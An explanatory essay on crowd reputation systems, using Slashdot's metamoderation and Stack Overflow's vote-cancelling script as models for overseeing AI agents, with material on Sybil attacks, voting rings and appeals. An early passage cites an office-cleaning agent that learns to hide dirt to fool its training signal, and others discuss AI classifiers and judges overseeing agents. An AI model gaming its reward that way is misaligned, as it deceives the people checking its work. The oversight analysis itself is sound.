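# Crowd reputation systems as a model for overseeing AI agents at scale

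## The problem: who rates the agents, and who checks the raters

A reputation system is a set of rules that turns many ratings of past conduct into a score or a set of rights. Online marketplaces and forums have used such systems since the 1990s to help strangers decide whom to trust. Developers are now building them for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user by searching, paying and sending messages on their own. Suppose a user asks her agent to get a contract translated. The agent searches an open directory and finds a thousand translation agents it has never dealt with. Each listing shows an average rating and a description written by the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it. Some ratings come from people and others from agents, some of which may belong to the operator whose listing they praise.

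Markets of roughly this kind exist. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 157 days of payments made through x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for online services automatically. They counted 66 million payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers, with a median payment of one cent. The 813 buyers whose choices they studied had an average of 381 candidate providers they had never paid before. Anyone can list a service under any description, and it makes little sense for a buyer spending one cent to hire an evaluator whose minimum charge may be a dollar.

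*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) randomly varied the prices, positions and ratings of products shown to AI shopping agents, and found that the agents favoured products with more ratings and higher average ratings. Anyone who can add ratings can therefore win sales. But agents do not always compare offers before buying. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), every model tested favoured the first offer it received so strongly that responding first gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Ratings have no effect when an agent buys without checking them, though newer models may be more willing to compare offers.

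### Why people cannot check every action

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the wider problem of supervising AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult for people to check item by item. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrated it with an agent that cleans an office. The best training signal would be the user's judgment after inspecting the office for a few hours. No user has time to do that for every training example, so developers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. An agent trained on that signal may learn to hide the dirt.

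A later definition, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, emphasized the difficulty of overseeing systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of work will overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. Ordinary software work provides some evidence for this. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double their output with AI. Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many proposed code changes, automated review came to cover more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later reverted stayed flat, so the thinner human review caused no harm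 detectable by this measure.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. Users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command partway through a session, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that classifier, and the testers worked in a mock environment where they had nothing to lose, so the 13.6% may well understate the care people take with their own files, though these conditions explain the decline over the session less easily.

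The usual response is to delegate the checking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes handing most of it to cheaper AI judges, which will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they check. This also requires an organisation that controls the agents and can read their logs. An open ecosystem, where anyone can add an account or agent without a central body's approval, has no such organisation. But the people and agents who have dealt with an agent know something about how it behaved, and a reputation system can pool what they know.

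### How a reputation system works, and how raters abuse it

A crowd reputation system collects ratings, aggregates them, and attaches consequences to the result. On eBay, buyers and sellers comment on each other after a trade, the site displays the feedback beside each name, and later traders act on it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites two studies in which negative comments lowered the prices that sellers obtained, at least for some goods. Good ratings can also bring rights, as when a forum lets well-rated members moderate others.

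Ratings can be skewed even when nobody cheats. eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a trade warranted it, apparently because they feared retaliation. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study funded by Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn that language models give praise too much weight relative to criticism when they pool reports about other agents. Some platforms have added a check on the raters. Slashdot, a technology news forum, asks users to judge whether other users' moderation was fair (metamoderation). Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, gives more weight to agreement among raters who usually disagree than to agreement among the like-minded (bridging).

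Deliberate abuse takes several forms, and a defence against one may not work against another. In collusion, raters secretly agree to favour or harm certain targets. For example, five translation agents with different operators might buy one-cent jobs from each other and give top marks every time. A group that upvotes its own members like this is called a voting ring. In brigading, many accounts attack one target together, as when a popular streamer tells his followers to give one star to an agent that refused his request, and three thousand of them do. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many accounts and passes them off as independent customers. Limiting everyone to one account would stop the Sybil attack but not the other two, because the streamer's followers and the five operators are all real, separate people.

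Enforcement then leads to appeals. When a directory expels an agent for fake reviews, the agent's operator may ask a person to review the decision. The appeal load is the number of challenged decisions multiplied by the time it takes to review each one. If a directory expels 10,000 agents in a month, operators appeal 5% of the expulsions, and each appeal takes half an hour to review, the load is 250 hours of staff work. The load is likely to be heavier with agents, because an agent can draft a plausible appeal in seconds while a human reviewer still needs half an hour to assess it.

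### Why counting votes fails when accounts are free

Suppose an agent does bad work for 60 customers and they all vote it down. Its operator then opens 100 accounts and votes it up with each. The agent now has an approval rate of 62.5%. On a five-star scale, 100 fives and 60 ones would give it an average of 3.5 and a median of five. If 41 more honest critics voted it down, the operator could regain the lead by opening two more accounts. Requiring a higher approval rate doesn't prevent this either. The operator would need 540 accounts to reach 90% approval against 60 critics, but these cost no more than 100 accounts if accounts are free.

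Accounts on x402 are nearly free. Ramji and colleagues estimate the transaction fee at 1.7 cents, and money that an operator moves between its own accounts stays with the operator. They calculated the cost of pushing a worthless provider up the rankings of all 813 buyers. If the rankings count distinct paying customers, a place in the top 25 costs $310 and first place costs $217,539. If they add up what similar customers have spent, first place costs two cents, because the operator can pay itself.

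The proposed remedy traces payments outward from the providers a buyer already uses. An account can influence that buyer's ranking only to the extent that it has spent money with those providers, and a fake customer does not get that money back. Ranking first for all 813 buyers then costs an attacker at least $8,259, a fifth of what those buyers spent in the 90 days examined. This guarantee holds only if the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already pays. The method also gives a new provider no rating until a customer with habits similar to the buyer's has tried it.

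A system could instead try to detect that the hundred accounts belong to one party. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which gave the attack its name, examines what a computer can learn about strangers it knows only through network messages. Two accounts can prove directly that they belong to different parties only by doing something one party could not, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. A party with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can therefore pass as a hundred participants. If the system tests accounts one after another, the same party can pass each test in turn and present as many accounts as it likes.

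If a new account needs five established members to vouch for it, a party that already controls five established accounts can admit any number more. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to tie accounts to parties, except under assumptions about equal resources and tight coordination that no large system meets.

With agents, accounts can far outnumber the parties behind them. Reid and colleagues recount that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 agents per identified owner. Running 88 agents isn't wrong in itself, but a reputation system shouldn't count their votes as 88 independent opinions. Reid and colleagues and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) both propose tying each agent's identity to the person or company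 behind it, so that a reputation system can recognise endorsements that all come from one operator. As of August 2026, no widely trusted issuer of such identities existed.

### What honest newcomers pay

Free accounts let a party escape a bad record as well as fake a good one through a Sybil attack, and Friedman and Resnick worked out how such escapes harm everyone else. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round, and each player chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheaters earn 0. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fixed fraction of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up any name's history.

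If names are permanent, players cooperate because anyone who breaks the rules is cheated in the next round. If players can change names freely, one can take the payoff of 2 for cheating, drop the name and return as a stranger whom everyone treats well. To prevent this, players must treat strangers badly enough that starting over brings no gain. In the solution Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues," newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them often enough to achieve this. Honest newcomers are cheated too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

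An alternative is to trust all newcomers and have everyone stop cooperating as soon as anybody cheats, but then a single mistyped key or malicious player ends cooperation for all. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium yields substantially more cooperation than paying dues. Under that system, each player loses about half a unit over a lifetime, or half the value of one honest meeting.

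How much that matters depends on how long players stay. If a fraction α leaves each round, the average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under permanent names. The loss is about 0.5% when players stay a hundred rounds on average and about 14% when they stay four. Agents that an operator creates for one job and then deletes would be among those losing the most, unless the record attaches to the operator.

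An entry fee can replace the dues and let others trust newcomers from the start. But a fee large enough to deter rich cheats also keeps out honest people who are poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer that a trusted intermediary issue each person only one pseudonym per community, using encryption so that even the intermediary can't learn who holds which name. In the model, this restores full cooperation and excludes nobody. But it requires the kind of central authority that Douceur found to be missing from open networks.

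Friedman and Resnick optimistically assume that every name has an accurate public record, setting aside whether players report honestly on one another. When players don't, the honest newcomer is probably even worse off, because she has no ratings and competes with cheats who have bought theirs.

### What to ask of each system

Slashdot, Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and Community Notes have operated under these pressures for years. *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* (2026) screened 160 papers on platform governance, trust systems and cooperating agents to find out which of the platforms' defences would transfer to AI. It reports that agents writing for a shared knowledge base face the same Sybil attacks and coordinated manipulation, along with new problems such as false claims that spread as agents cite one another. Raters can be wrong even when they don't collude, and the review's central conclusion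 is that rules about conduct cannot keep these false claims out without external verification.

For comparing the platforms, three questions are useful:

- How much collusion did anyone find, and what did it cost the colluders?
- What did mass voting do to scores and outcomes?
- How many decisions did people challenge, and how many of those did reviewers overturn?

The first question should include what colluders lose when they are caught, because detection may deter nobody if a banned party can open another account the same afternoon. Reversal rates, the shares of decisions later overturned, need a stated denominator. If reviewers overturn 100 of the 500 appeals in the directory example above, the rate is 20% of appeals but 1% of all expulsions. Even the lower figure leaves out operators who had a good case but did not appeal.

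Undetected collusion is missing from every count. A platform that catches 200 voting rings may have had 210 or 2,000, and a rise in the number caught can mean more cheating or a better detector. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of open registries in which agents collect ratings, had a related problem. It flagged feedback as the work of Sybil accounts from signs such as a shared source of funds, then recalculated each agent's score without it. Many agents had no ratings left, so their inflated scores could not be compared with clean ones. The other agents' remaining feedback could still have included fake ratings, because an operator who funded each account separately could have escaped the funding check.

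## Slashdot: rationed votes and review of the moderators

On Slashdot, founded in 1997, readers discuss technology stories that paid editors select. In 2003 the site drew about a third of a million visitors a day and a median of 257 comments per story, some of them posted anonymously. To sort the comments, Slashdot temporarily let thousands of readers rate them, a few votes at a time, and asked other readers to review those ratings.

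*Slashdot Moderation* (CmdrTaco, 1999) explains how experience led the site to ration votes. CmdrTaco is the username of Rob Malda, the site's founder. At first the staff deleted annoying comments themselves, and then Malda picked about 25 moderators by hand. When comments reached thousands a day, he added 400 people whose own comments the first group had rated highly. He had to revoke access for several dozen of them almost immediately because of abuse, so a record of good comments did not guarantee fair moderation. He cut the moderators' allowances from hundreds of points to dozens. By September 1999 almost any regular reader could become a moderator, with five points to spend.

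### How the two layers work

Every comment had a score from -1 to +5. Anonymous comments started at 0, and registered users' comments normally started at +1. A user's karma was a running tally that depended mainly on how moderators had rated the user's earlier comments. High karma could raise the starting score to +2, and low karma could lower it to -1. Moderators rated a comment by choosing a label such as "Insightful" or "Troll", which raised or lowered its score by one.

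Slashdot kept low-scoring comments on the site but hid them by default. The default settings showed top-level comments scored +1 or above and replies scored +4 or above. An ordinary reply therefore needed upvotes from three moderators before readers on those settings saw it.

Each vote used one of a moderator's five points. Unused points expired after three days because CmdrTaco wanted to stop people saving them for a story they had strong opinions about. Nobody could both moderate and post in the same discussion. The software chose moderators from logged-in users who had non-negative karma and read the site about as often as the average user, and it excluded the newest few thousand accounts. Excluding new accounts delays a Sybil attack by a few weeks but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can open accounts and wait.

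In metamoderation, the second layer, users saw a random selection of past votes, along with the comments and the moderators' labels, and marked each vote fair or unfair. According to Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation*, the oldest 92.5% of accounts were eligible to do this. The verdicts could change a moderator's karma and therefore their chance of moderating again. They did not change the comment's score, which another moderator could correct only by spending a point in the opposite direction.

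Metamoderation also replaced most appeals. In 1999 CmdrTaco invited complaints about unfair votes, reviewed them himself and usually disagreed with them. The later help page directs people with such complaints to metamoderation instead. Reviewers checked votes whether or not anyone had objected, so complaining did not affect an author's chance of a review. Slashdot published no count of complaints, so the appeal load cannot be calculated.

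### How far reviewers agreed with moderators

In *Slash(dot) and Burn*, Lampe and Resnick (2004) analysed the site's logs from 31 May to 30 July 2003. The logs contained 489,948 comments, 293,608 moderations and 1,576,937 metamoderations. In that period, 24,069 users moderated, casting a median of seven votes each. The busiest unpaid moderator cast 164 votes, fewer than three a day. Paid editors had unlimited points but cast only 2.4% of the votes.

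Metamoderators agreed with the moderator in 92% of their verdicts. Agreement was 94% for upward votes and 77% for downward ones, so metamoderators objected to downward votes nearly four times as often. Because 79% of all votes were upward, the overall figure mainly reflects decisions to promote a comment. In a system that mostly punishes bad conduct, agreement should be closer to 77%.

Only 453 moderators, about 2% of the total, were judged "unfair" in more than half of their reviews. But occasional disagreement was normal, and just 14% of moderators never received an "unfair" verdict.

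These figures are good evidence that most participants had similar views about what deserved promotion, but they may overstate the agreement. Reviewers saw the moderator's label before they judged it, and someone who sees a comment labeled "Troll" may be more likely to accept that label than to choose it themselves. As a stronger test, Lampe and Resnick suggest asking a random sample of users what score a comment should have.

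Newcomers were less able to apply the norms than they believed. Lampe and Johnston, in *Follow the (Slash) dot* (2005), surveyed 233 people who had recently opened accounts. Their average agreement that they could write a highly rated comment was 3.66 on a five-point scale. Among those who had posted, this confidence was not significantly correlated with the scores they received (correlation 0.14). The newcomers may have disagreed about what makes a good comment, or some may have posted things they knew others would dislike.

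Lampe, Zube and colleagues (2014) report in *Crowdsourcing civility* that Slashdot users came to agree more about which comments deserved moderation and how. They also found that posting and moderation in the site's political forum differed from the rest of the site, but concluded that the system could support civil discussion on a large scale.

### What the second layer cost

Each moderator's vote received about 5.4 reviews from metamoderators on average. If each review took ten seconds, the 1.58 million reviews would have taken about 4,380 hours, or the work of a dozen full-time employees over the two months. Slashdot could manage this many reviews because 18,799 volunteers shared the work, averaging 14 minutes each.

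Smaller communities may not find enough volunteers to review their moderators. Navarro and Simon (2008), in *Barrapunto vs. Slashdot*, compared the 2003 figures with two months of activity on Barrapunto, Slashdot's Spanish-language sister site. Similar shares of users moderated on the two sites (1.8% on Barrapunto and 2.1% on Slashdot), but only 8% of Barrapunto's comment writers also metamoderated, compared with 31% on Slashdot. They remark that controlling the moderation process "seems useless" on Barrapunto, but one cannot tell from low turnout whether the moderators needed checking.

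A third of Slashdot's metamoderators posted no comments during the two months, so they had no recent comment scores of their own to protect. But on Barrapunto, 98% of metamoderators also wrote comments. A smaller site like Barrapunto may therefore have to rely on reviewers who compete for attention with the people they review.

### Errors that nobody reversed

Metamoderation could identify bad moderators but still leave many of their bad scores in place. Lampe and Resnick examined votes that at least two-thirds of metamoderators had called unfair, and found that another moderator later voted the other way on 34% of the upward votes and 40% of the downward ones.

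Comments that had already lost points were the least likely to recover. Other moderators countered 57% of unfair downward votes on comments at +4, but only 25% on comments at -1. Display settings probably explain some of this difference, because moderators, like other readers, could hide low-scoring comments and so would not see the votes that needed correcting.

Moderators were also slow to vote. Comments that received any vote got their first after a median of 83 minutes. Half of a typical story's comments had appeared within 174 minutes, but more than 40% of the comments that reached +4 took longer than that to get there. Moderators demoted comments faster, taking a median of 28 minutes to vote them down to 0 or below, since a single vote was enough to take an ordinary comment from +1 to 0.

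Moderators voted on 59% of the comments in the first fifth of a discussion and 7% of those in the last fifth. Late comments may have been worse, since others had already made the good points. The disadvantage remained after Lampe and Resnick controlled for the author's karma, anonymity and the length of the comment, but none of these measures quality directly. They also found that, among comments that received a vote, early ones waited a median of 22 minutes for it and late ones 288 minutes, which suggests that moderators were paying less attention later in the discussion.

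Lampe and Resnick could not tell how much of the problem came from inattention and how much from moderators following earlier votes. To reduce inattention, they proposed a special view for moderators that keeps new and recently moderated comments visible. If enough moderators saw a comment and left it alone, the system would treat its score as correct. Each moderator would have to do slightly more work. Giving early voters more weight would also produce scores sooner, but one careless or biased person could then do more harm.

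### What a voting ring could have done

None of these measurements tests for organised collusion. Lampe and Resnick did not examine whether particular moderators kept promoting the same authors, and a moderator in a voting ring need not resemble the 453 dissenters. If five friends promote one another's reasonably good comments and ignore equally good ones by strangers, each vote can look fair. A metamoderator judging votes one at a time would be unlikely to notice the favouritism.

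Rationing did make it harder for a ring to raise a comment's score. Lampe and Johnston report that in one week of September 2004, about 67,000 users were eligible to moderate and the site selected about 5,000 a day. If every eligible user was equally likely to be selected, each had about a 7.5% chance per day. Points lasted three days, so a ring of five would have had about one member with points at any time. Lifting a comment from +1 to +5 took four people, so a ring would have needed about 20 eligible accounts to do this reliably.

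But a ring would probably have used more of its points than honest moderators did. At five points each, 5,000 moderators a day received 25,000 points, while the 2003 logs contain only about 4,800 votes a day. The figures come from different years, but they suggest that most points expired unused. Members of a ring would have had a strong incentive to use all of theirs, which would have given them several times the influence of the same number of honest moderators.

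Slashdot also faced other kinds of organised abuse. According to the blog Oblomovka's notes on a talk by Jamie McCarthy, who worked on Slashdot, groups of trolls used scripts and chat channels to flood discussions. They routed their posts through more than 10,000 open proxies, which are badly secured computers that hide where a message comes from. Slashdot began testing commenters' connections for such proxies, a defence separate from the voting system. The floods diminished, but McCarthy wanted another year before judging whether the measure had worked.

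### Earning a reputation and then spending it

Karma gives posters something to lose, but it can also shield bad work from scrutiny. *Moderated Online Communities and User-Generated Content* (Chen, Xu and Whinston, 2009) models this problem mathematically. In the model, dedicated posters always give their honest views, a fixed share of which are useful. The other posters are opportunists who want readers. Each time they post, they choose whether to make an effort, which produces a useful comment, or to post something worthless. A poster has a high reputation if their last comment proved useful and a low one otherwise.

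Moderators check some comments immediately. A comment that they find useful gets the maximum readership, set at 1, and one that they find worthless gets none. An unchecked comment gets as many readers as the average quality of its author's reputation group warrants, and its quality comes to light only afterwards. An opportunist makes an effort when

α + β(v₁ − v₀) > c

where α is the chance of an immediate check, c is the cost of effort, v₁ and v₀ are the values of having a high or low reputation from then on, and β is the weight the poster gives to the future.

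If moderators check high- and low-reputation posters equally often, the high-reputation posters are better on average. The reverse can be true when moderators check low-reputation posters more often. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, half the posters are dedicated, and half of the dedicated posters' comments are useful. Moderators check half the comments by low-reputation posters and none by high-reputation posters. Opportunists then make an effort only when their reputation is low.

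Suppose there are 200 such posters, with 50 of each type in each group. In the high-reputation group, the dedicated posters produce 25 useful comments and the opportunists produce none, so 25% of the group's comments are useful. In the low-reputation group, the dedicated posters also produce 25, but the opportunists produce 50, so 75% are useful. In the next round, the opportunists swap groups.

Readers in the model know this and discount high reputations. In the example, solving the equations shows that a high reputation is worth about 2.08 to an opportunist and a low one 2.29. Opportunists therefore work to gain the readers that an immediate check brings, since moving into the high-reputation group would not benefit them. Slashdot's software did not apply this discount, so a comment from a user with high karma could start at +2 regardless of how that user had behaved that week.

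Chen and colleagues also found that this pattern can be a site's best option when checking is expensive. In their model, a site should never check high-reputation posters more closely than the rest. It should check both groups equally or only those with low reputations, depending on the mix of posters and the cost of checking. They recommend metamoderation to make checks more accurate, because accurate checks can be less frequent and still motivate posters, but their model does not include the cost of this second layer.

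They did not test the model on data, and Slashdot in 2003 does not fit its most worrying case. Moderators voted on 30% of comments that started at +2 and only 9% of those that started at -1, so posters with high karma received more attention. Nearly all of it was favourable, and only 2.1% of comments that started at +2 finished lower. These posters may have earned this treatment, or moderators may have deferred to their reputations.

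Real karma also carries over from one comment to the next. O'Reilly's *Moderation Configuration Variables* gives the default settings of Slash, the software that runs the site. Karma ranges from -25 to 50, and a user needs more than 25 to start comments at +2. If each downward vote removes one point of karma, a user at the maximum can receive 24 of them and still start comments at +2. Slashdot limited how fast users could lose karma by temporarily banning those who received several downward votes in a short time.

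In TurnKey Linux's *An experiment*, a Slashdot user describes taking an account from neutral karma to "excellent", the top grade, in 48 hours. He revived an unused account from 1998 and paid $5 for a subscription that showed him stories before other people, so he could draft comments in advance. Six of his seven test comments reached +5 and the other reached +4. Lists of links from a quick web search rose fastest. Because this was one person's informal trial, it is unclear how much of the result was due to early posting rather than the old account or the comments themselves, but it is consistent with the advantage that early comments had in the logs.

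Slashdot originally showed karma as a number with no upper limit, which McCarthy called a mistake. Users competed to raise their karma, and according to him this competition collapsed when the site replaced the number with a word such as "good".

### What became of metamoderation

By September 2008 Slashdot had changed what it asked metamoderators to do. *Change in metamoderation feels confusing* (2008), a bug report on the software-hosting site SourceForge, says that the new instructions were to rate the original comment plus or minus instead of judging the moderator's vote. The user who filed the report had at first used plus and minus to agree or disagree with the moderator, and suspected an error in the instructions.

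Another user complained on SourceForge that metamoderation had become "an additional moderation pass". The user pointed out that a comment can be off topic and still worth reading. A reviewer could properly give such a comment a plus, which would look like disagreement with a moderator who had correctly labeled it "Offtopic".

Neither report explains why Slashdot made the change. The site's undated help page still describes reviewers marking votes "Fair", so the older method may have returned or the page may be out of date. Lampe and Resnick's 92% figure applies only to the older method, because a plus or minus on a comment does not record whether the reviewer thought the moderator was fair.

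## Stack Overflow: voting rings, reversed votes and closed questions

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's technical questions. It is the largest of the 173 sites in the Stack Exchange network, which one company runs. Slashdot's software picked its moderators and gave them a few votes at a time, but Stack Overflow users who have earned the right to vote keep it and choose which posts to vote on. A group of friends can therefore vote for one another whenever they like.

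### How votes become powers

An upvote normally adds ten points to the author's reputation. Users also earn two points each time the owner of a post accepts their edit to it. To get a neglected question answered, a user can offer a bounty of 50 to 500 of their own points, which go to the author of the chosen answer.

Users gain powers in stages as their reputation grows. They can first flag and edit posts, and later close or delete them in agreement with other users, according to *AI Didn’t Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025). IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) reports that users get limited access to moderation tools at 10,000 points. A small number of elected moderators can act alone.

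These powers make fake points more harmful than they would be on a site that only displayed points. If eleven people upvote everything the others write, each post earns its author 100 points, and a member reaches 10,000 after 100 posts. One moderator described a high-reputation user who put bounties on three questions to raise another user to the level where moderation privileges begin.

Users need a minimum reputation to vote. When the company proposed dropping this requirement, community members told Wu and colleagues that the rule protected the ranking of answers from inexperienced users. But groups of newcomers can help one another reach the minimum. One user complained about new accounts that asked off-topic questions and accepted one another's answers within five minutes, before anyone could close the questions. The accepted answers earned the accounts enough points to start upvoting.

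Points can also help people find work. Employers sometimes treat reputation as a sign of skill, according to a study of more than 93,000 high-reputation users summarised in IEEE Computer Society's *A Question (and an Answer) about Expertise in the Stack Overflow Universe* (2023). For 12% of these users, the reputation rested on a single answer, and nearly 14% had earned more than half their points by asking questions. One question drew almost 28,000 upvotes, worth about 280,000 points. Reputation can therefore overstate expertise even when nobody cheats.

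### What users reported about cheating

Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, began with the discussion sites where users debate the rules. In March 2018 they searched for "voting ring", found 8,551 posts and coded a random 1,697 of them. Only 74 described a way of gaming reputation. The preprint sorts these into six kinds, while the version published later lists four. The six are:

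- voting rings;
- bounty gaming, in which a user awards a bounty to a friend, or offers one so that friends can upvote the question;
- revenge voting, in which someone downvotes a person who has, for example, criticised their post;
- badge hunting, in which ring members vote a question down and its answer up to win a badge for good answers to bad questions;
- edit gaming, in which users make meaningless edits for two points each;
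- closing rings, whose members try to get a particular person's questions closed.

Voting rings came up most often, but Mazloomzadeh and colleagues had searched for that phrase, so the ranking is weak evidence of how common each kind of fraud is. Some cases also fit more than one kind of abuse. One post described students at a single university who had apparently created dozens of accounts and used them to ask terrible questions, answer them with mostly plagiarised text and upvote the results. That is a Sybil attack and, if several students were involved, also collusion.

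### Looking for rings without seeing the votes

The company publishes copies of the site's posts but removes the record of who voted for whom. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues therefore looked for rings in the pattern of answers. They selected every pair of users who had each answered at least one of the other's questions, which gave them 21,072 users and 50,331 answers. An algorithm then divided these users into groups with unusually dense links. For each pair in a group, it calculates

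Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m

where Aᵢⱼ is the number of answers the two users exchanged, kᵢ and kⱼ are the numbers each exchanged with everyone, and m is the total in the network. The second term is the number expected by chance. In a network of 50,000 answers, two users with ten exchanges each would be expected to share 0.001. If all ten were with each other, they would exceed this by 9.999. The algorithm moves users between groups to make the total excess as large as it can.

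Dense groups can be innocent, so Mazloomzadeh and colleagues added tests. The version that performed best treated a group as suspicious if it was isolated from other users and its members had given one another at least eight answers, each within 24 hours of the question. It flagged 37 groups containing 111 users. Another version required at least ten answers, all accepted by the asker, and flagged 29 groups.

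A second method flagged sudden jumps in reputation. Active users gained about 15 points on average between consecutive quarterly copies of the site's data. The lowest threshold was a gain of about 435 points, which takes 44 upvotes to exceed, and it flagged 20,566 users. The highest, about 1,965 points, flagged 1,858. A busy, honest expert could exceed the lowest threshold and perhaps the highest.

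Mazloomzadeh and colleagues checked their results against each flagged user's public reputation history, which shows when the site has taken points away. The site had taken points from 73% of the 111 users flagged by the best version of the group method and 69% of those flagged by the accepted-answers version. For the jump method, the figure was 61% to 87%, depending on the threshold. They summarise the results as 60–80%, but the figure was only 41% to 62% for versions of the group method that looked for near-identical posts.

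Lost points are weak evidence of fraud, because the site also removes points when voters delete their accounts for unrelated reasons. The users with sudden jumps and lost points had an average reputation of 19,190, equivalent to about 1,900 upvotes, so at least one of their voters may well have left since. On average, the site had taken 147 points from each of them, less than 1% of their reputation. For users found through isolated groups, it had taken 260 points out of an average of 5,501, or about 5%. The group method therefore has better support, even though a smaller share of the users it flagged had lost points.

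### What the rings lost

At least one member had lost points in 30 of the 37 groups, but every member had lost points in only 20. In the accepted-answers version, the figures were 25 and 10 of 29 groups. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suspect that the site missed the remaining members, but acknowledge that it may have relied on information they lacked, since the company can see the votes. Two colleagues who answer each other's questions about an obscure program, for example, may never have voted dishonestly. The study would also miss any ring whose members upvoted one another without exchanging answers.

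The site often acted quickly, removing points while the group was still posting in 24 of the 30 groups in which somebody lost any. But many of the people who lost points carried on. Those found by either method had lost points about five to seven times on average, and one had lost them 78 times. These figures leave out everyone the site banned, because banned accounts no longer appear in the data, so they cannot show how often a ban ended the cheating.

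Punishment also depended on what else a user had contributed. In 2016 the moderator Brad Larson explained why he had deleted one user's account from a ring that was promoting poor or incorrect posts. The account had contributed little besides coordinated votes. Those of the user's friends who had made more significant contributions received a strong warning, and company employees cancelled their votes. A site has good reason to keep people who write useful answers, but this policy means a ring member can gain protection by writing a few.

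### The script that cancels votes

Most enforcement against suspicious votes is automatic. According to the Stack Overflow company blog post *More Voting Anomalies*, a script runs every day and cancels votes whose pattern is too far outside the statistical norm. It also deletes extra accounts created to vote for or against a target. The company keeps the exact rules secret so that people cannot adapt to them. For example, if members of a voting ring knew that the script acted on ten votes for the same author in a day, they could cast only nine.

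The script can cancel votes without proof that anyone cheated. A help page quoted by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues gives two examples of votes that the system cancels. In one, a user loses an argument and downvotes everything the other person has written. In the other, a reader finds a great answer and upvotes all of its author's posts. The reader may sincerely admire the work, but the votes resemble those of a friend in a voting ring.

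On one day in September 2018, a user with a reputation of 4,551 gained 30 points from three upvotes and lost 1,820, the equivalent of 182 upvotes, because the site had cancelled votes. The user's history did not show who had cast them, so the user could not show which, if any, were honest. Users can also lose privileges when honest votes are cancelled. Someone with 10,300 points who wrongly loses 40 upvotes falls to 9,900 and no longer qualifies for the moderation tools. Outsiders cannot tell how often honest votes are cancelled, because the company publishes neither its rules nor its error rate.

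The company limited the harm from mistakes by keeping the penalty small. It promised in a blog post not to ban anyone for anomalous votes, though the later help page says that staff or moderators may investigate if the pattern continues. Staff may also preserve the votes of a departing user who has cast many, so that other people keep the points from those votes.

The script also protects targets of revenge voting, since cancelling downvotes restores their points. But it may miss smaller attacks. One user reported two mass downvotings and two "under-the-radar" attacks, in which the attacker downvoted three or four of the user's top-rated questions. Vote secrecy protects honest voters, but it also prevents the target of an attack below the threshold from seeing that the downvotes came from one person.

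### Reopening a question as an appeal

Users with enough reputation can vote to close a question they think breaks the rules, and others can't answer it while it is closed. An author who disagrees can try to get it reopened. The support guide for Stack Enterprise, the company's product for businesses, advises people to edit the question first, then leave a comment explaining why it should be open, or vote to reopen it if they have votes left. A closed question is likely to stay closed unless somebody takes an interest in it, whereas Slashdot's metamoderators checked votes whether or not anyone had complained.

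On Server Fault, a sister site for system administrators, moderators and users closed 4,322 questions in 2020 and reopened 32, or 0.7%, according to the site's yearly table, *2020* (2021). Some of the 32 may have been closed in an earlier year. Software Engineering, another site in the network, had a similar rate in 2018. It closed 2,728 questions, according to a user's reply to *2019 a year in moderation*, and reopened 31, or 1.1%, according to *2018 a year in moderation*.

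The reopening rate is different when measured as a share of appeals. Server Fault's reviewers completed 545 reviews of questions proposed for reopening, compared with 6,138 in the queue for closing questions. Several people may review the same question. If each question received three reviews, the 545 reviews covered about 180 questions, and the 32 reopenings would be 18% of them. This assumes that every reopened question went through the queue, which may be wrong because moderators can reopen questions on their own. The appeal load was light. At one minute per review, the 545 reviews would have taken about nine hours over the year.

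A low reopening rate could mean that reviewers closed the right questions. It could also mean that askers did not know how to appeal, lacked the reputation to vote, or had already found help elsewhere. Appeals often went to people from the same small group that had closed the questions. On Server Fault, for example, moderators accounted for 82% of the closures and 78% of the reopenings.

The previous year's figures suggest that the reopening rate depends heavily on how reviewers behave. In 2019 Server Fault closed 5,368 questions and reopened 165, or 3.1%. Nearly all of the fall in reopenings came from moderators, who reopened 161 questions in 2019 and 25 in 2020. Their decisions to close questions are unlikely to have become four times as accurate in a year. They may have changed how they handled appeals, or fewer people may have asked for questions to be reopened.

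The share of questions closed on Software Engineering also rose sharply, from 39.8% in 2018 to 56.7% in 2019. Either the questions got worse or the reviewers got stricter, and the closure rate alone doesn't show which. A better test would be to give a random sample of closed questions to new reviewers, without telling them the original decision, and ask which they would close.

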